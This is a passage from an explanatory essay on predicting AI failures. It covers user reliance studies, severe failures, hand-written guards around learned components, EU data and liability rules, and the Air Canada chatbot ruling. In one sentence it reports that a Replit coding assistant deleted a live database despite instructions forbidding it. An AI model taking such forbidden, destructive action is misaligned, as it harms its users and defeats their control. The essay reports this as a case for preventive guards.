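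Of eight models, GPT-4 best matched the expectations of users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. It was the worst match for users who required 99% confidence, because its successes led people to expect too much. The difference was small, however, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best model scoring 0.392. The comparison also used predictions of what people would believe, not their actual choices.

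Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can perform worse in use. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user might see B solve a multivariable problem and assume that it can do all mathematics. Suppose the user gives A 100 arithmetic questions and B 100 questions in each of the three subjects. A gets all of its questions right, while B gets 200 of its 300 right.

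B's accuracy is lower, but it gives 100 more correct answers. If each correct answer adds 1 and each error subtracts L, B is worth 200 − 100L and A is worth 100. B is therefore worse only if an error does more harm than a correct answer does good, which is almost certainly true for medical advice but may not be for trivia.

### More recent experiments with users

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks discourage people from relying on AI more than errors on hard tasks do. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

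The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to matter more.

Participants also adjusted their bids much less than the error rates seem to justify. A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents on average at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at 50%. When the number of errors rose from one to five, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. This comparison is rough because many people dislike gambling. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have doubted that they could. The researchers created the errors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how people react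 to the failures of any current model.

Other research suggests that people look for the wrong signs of failure. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people wrongly judged a task's difficulty for a language model by its difficulty for humans. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessing chatbots' answers relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations, although a long, formal answer with several citations can still contain false information.

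Teaching users about a system's failures can help them anticipate when it will fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use a language model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and considered the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating failures.

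After the lesson, participants' accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and no comparison group saw the questions twice without the lesson. The descriptions also concerned GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the results are weak evidence about what ordinary users could learn about current chatbots.

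Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures of whether a group of cases is worth teaching people about. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the referral example, the 150 recognisable cases have a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 100/50, or 2. If the errors were instead spread evenly across all cases, any 150 cases would have a coverage of about 15% and an error ratio of about 0.11.

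The researchers applied these measures to school mathematics problems, divided into 49 types. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five types had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they contained 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one type had a ratio that high, and it contained 11.2% of the errors. As a system improves, its remaining errors may become harder to describe in a short lesson. However, these figures exclude one type of problem on which accuracy was 0%, which would have been the easiest failure to teach.

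An earlier experiment found that similar lessons didn't make people and a language model more accurate together. Stringham and colleagues point out that knowing when the model is likely to be wrong doesn't help someone who can't answer the question themselves. In the referral example, a person with a 4% error rate is available, but many people use a chatbot because they have nobody like that to ask.

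### Severe failures

A predictable failure can still be too harmful to accept. In the referral example, 26 errors are better than the person's 40 only if the errors are about equally serious. Suppose each of the person's errors does 1 unit of harm, but one in ten of the 26 does 20 units and the rest do 1. The total harm is then about 75 units, compared with 40 for the person alone.

An average can hide rare catastrophic failures, so Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score for AI agents. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. They also argue that agents need to be more reliable when they act with less supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but not where its output takes effect immediately.

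Foreseeing a severe failure makes it easier to prevent. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A company that foresees this can deny the assistant permission to delete anything, and doesn't need to predict when it will try. If a company foresees a catastrophic failure but has no such way to prevent it, that is a reason not to use the system.

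### Risks to other people

A system can endanger people who didn't choose to rely on it. A passenger may choose a driverless car that endangers a road worker behind a row of cones, and a hospital may choose a diagnostic program whose errors harm its patients.

Human drivers, like driverless cars, endanger people who never agreed to the risk. If driverless cars injure fewer bystanders, banning them would leave bystanders worse off. But a lower overall crash rate doesn't show that road workers or cyclists are safer, so the comparison must cover those groups specifically. People in these groups can't individually refuse the risk, so a public authority has to decide for them whether it is acceptable.

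Failures that are easier to predict can also be less fair. In the first version of the referral example, all 100 errors fall on 150 people, who might be speakers of a dialect that the system handles badly. Each of them has a two in three chance of an error, compared with one in ten for everybody in the second version. The first system is much better if a competent person handles those 150 cases, but much worse for those 150 people if nobody refers them. Even with referral, they may have to wait longer than everyone else.

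### Users' knowledge and changing use

Developers may know about failures that users don't. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers show users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. This is better than reporting only average accuracy, but users still have to remember the descriptions and apply them correctly, which was difficult even for some of Stringham's participants.

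It is usually safer for the system to enforce its own limits. A passenger doesn't need to know which roads flood if the car won't take those roads in heavy rain. But if the car fails to notice that a lane is closed, the passenger may be the only one who does, and needs a way to stop the car.

People also change how they use a system over time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, and a system's success can encourage it. Nobody used early language models for addition, because they were obviously bad at it. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe how later models' success with long sums could lead people to use them as calculators, even though a model could still fail to add 3913 and 92.

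The deployment distribution q(x) depends partly on what users have seen the system do. Suppose the system in the referral example does so well that staff begin to give it 200 cases of a new kind, on which it errs 30% of the time. The warning doesn't flag these cases, so the number of errors rises from 6 to 66. The system hasn't changed, and the original test results are still correct for the original 1,000 cases.

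Developers can block new uses until they have tested them, and can record what users ask the system to do. This is practical for a diagnostic program that accepts only one type of scan, but much harder for a general chatbot, which people buy because it will attempt almost anything. Updates cause trouble for experienced users too, because they may keep relying on a system for tasks it no longer does well.

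### Approval based on training data

Before approving a system, regulators could require evidence that its training data covers the intended use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes this approach in its guidance on machine learning. An applicant describes the conditions in which the learned part will operate, then shows that the data covers those conditions and represents them well. The applicant must also provide other evidence, including tests of the trained model.

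Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the law, and work out how to address them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

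Article 10 doesn't directly apply to either of the main examples so far. A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, and the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules.

Requiring good coverage is sensible because it gives developers a reason to look for gaps while they can still fill them. But good coverage alone can't show that a system is safe to rely on. Fifty copies of an image classifier trained on the same photographs differed in how they handled pixelated ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code and on insecure code had very different effects, even though the two datasets had the same gaps. Whether data is "sufficiently representative" also depends on how the developer divides inputs into kinds. The AI Act accordingly has separate requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Its oversight rules require providers to enable the people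 supervising a system to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

### Guarding the learned part

A different approach is to rely as little as possible on the learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the methods engineers use for aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Engineers can prevent faults by understanding a design thoroughly, or they can detect and correct errors before they cause a failure. They can also limit the harm a failure does, as when a faulty train stops.

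The most critical systems are typically meant to fail less than once in a billion uses. Testing alone can't demonstrate this, because by the 3/n rule used earlier for cars, it would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this isn't currently feasible for learned systems, because developers arrive at their inner workings by experiment.

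They therefore recommend surrounding the learned part with simpler components that check or limit what it does. If a chatbot drafts prescriptions, for example, a short program written by hand could reject every dose above a fixed maximum for the drug. The hospital could then rule out those overdoses without knowing what data the chatbot was trained on or when it is likely to fail. The program wouldn't reject a safe dose of the wrong drug, so the hospital would need another check for that.

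This approach requires people to specify which outcomes are unacceptable and detect them, but not to predict where the learned part will fail. It is easy to specify that a dose must not exceed a maximum, but much harder to specify what makes an answer to an open question misleading.

Detection is the main difficulty in driving. A simple program can check that a planned path doesn't cross a lane marked as closed, but detecting the cones that mark the closure usually requires a learned system. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest using several different methods of perception and restricting each learned component to narrow operating conditions. They also accept that developers need to make the learned components as reliable as they can, so in practice the two approaches overlap.

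A guard's mistakes can also cause harm. A train can usually stop safely, but a car that stops whenever its guard can't confirm that it's safe to continue may block an ambulance or cause a crash on a freeway. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn about failures caused by unexpected interactions between components that each work as designed. Waymo's school-bus failures resemble these, and better data about buses might not have prevented them. A separate rule against moving while a bus's stop arm is out might have prevented them, if the car could still detect the arm.

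When a system could cause serious harm and a simple guard exists, the guard is a better basis for approval than data coverage, because it also protects against failures nobody predicted. Data coverage matters most when the guard itself must depend on learned perception.

### Foreseeability and liability

Whether anyone could have foreseen a failure also affects who is liable for it. Zhou and colleagues say liability applies when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. In their view, a harm should count as foreseeable if any available diligent method could have predicted it, even if the designers did not. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by not looking for failures.

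The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, has a similar test. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. As methods for predicting failures improve, this defence should become harder to use.

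Users can't be expected to know everything a company could have found out. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

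A failure can be predictable enough to make a company liable without being predictable enough for users to avoid it. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the specific instance. In the referral example with evenly spread errors, users can't tell which of the 1,000 answers will be wrong. But the company can expect about 100 errors, so it can set aside money to compensate the people those errors harm, or decide not to sell the system.
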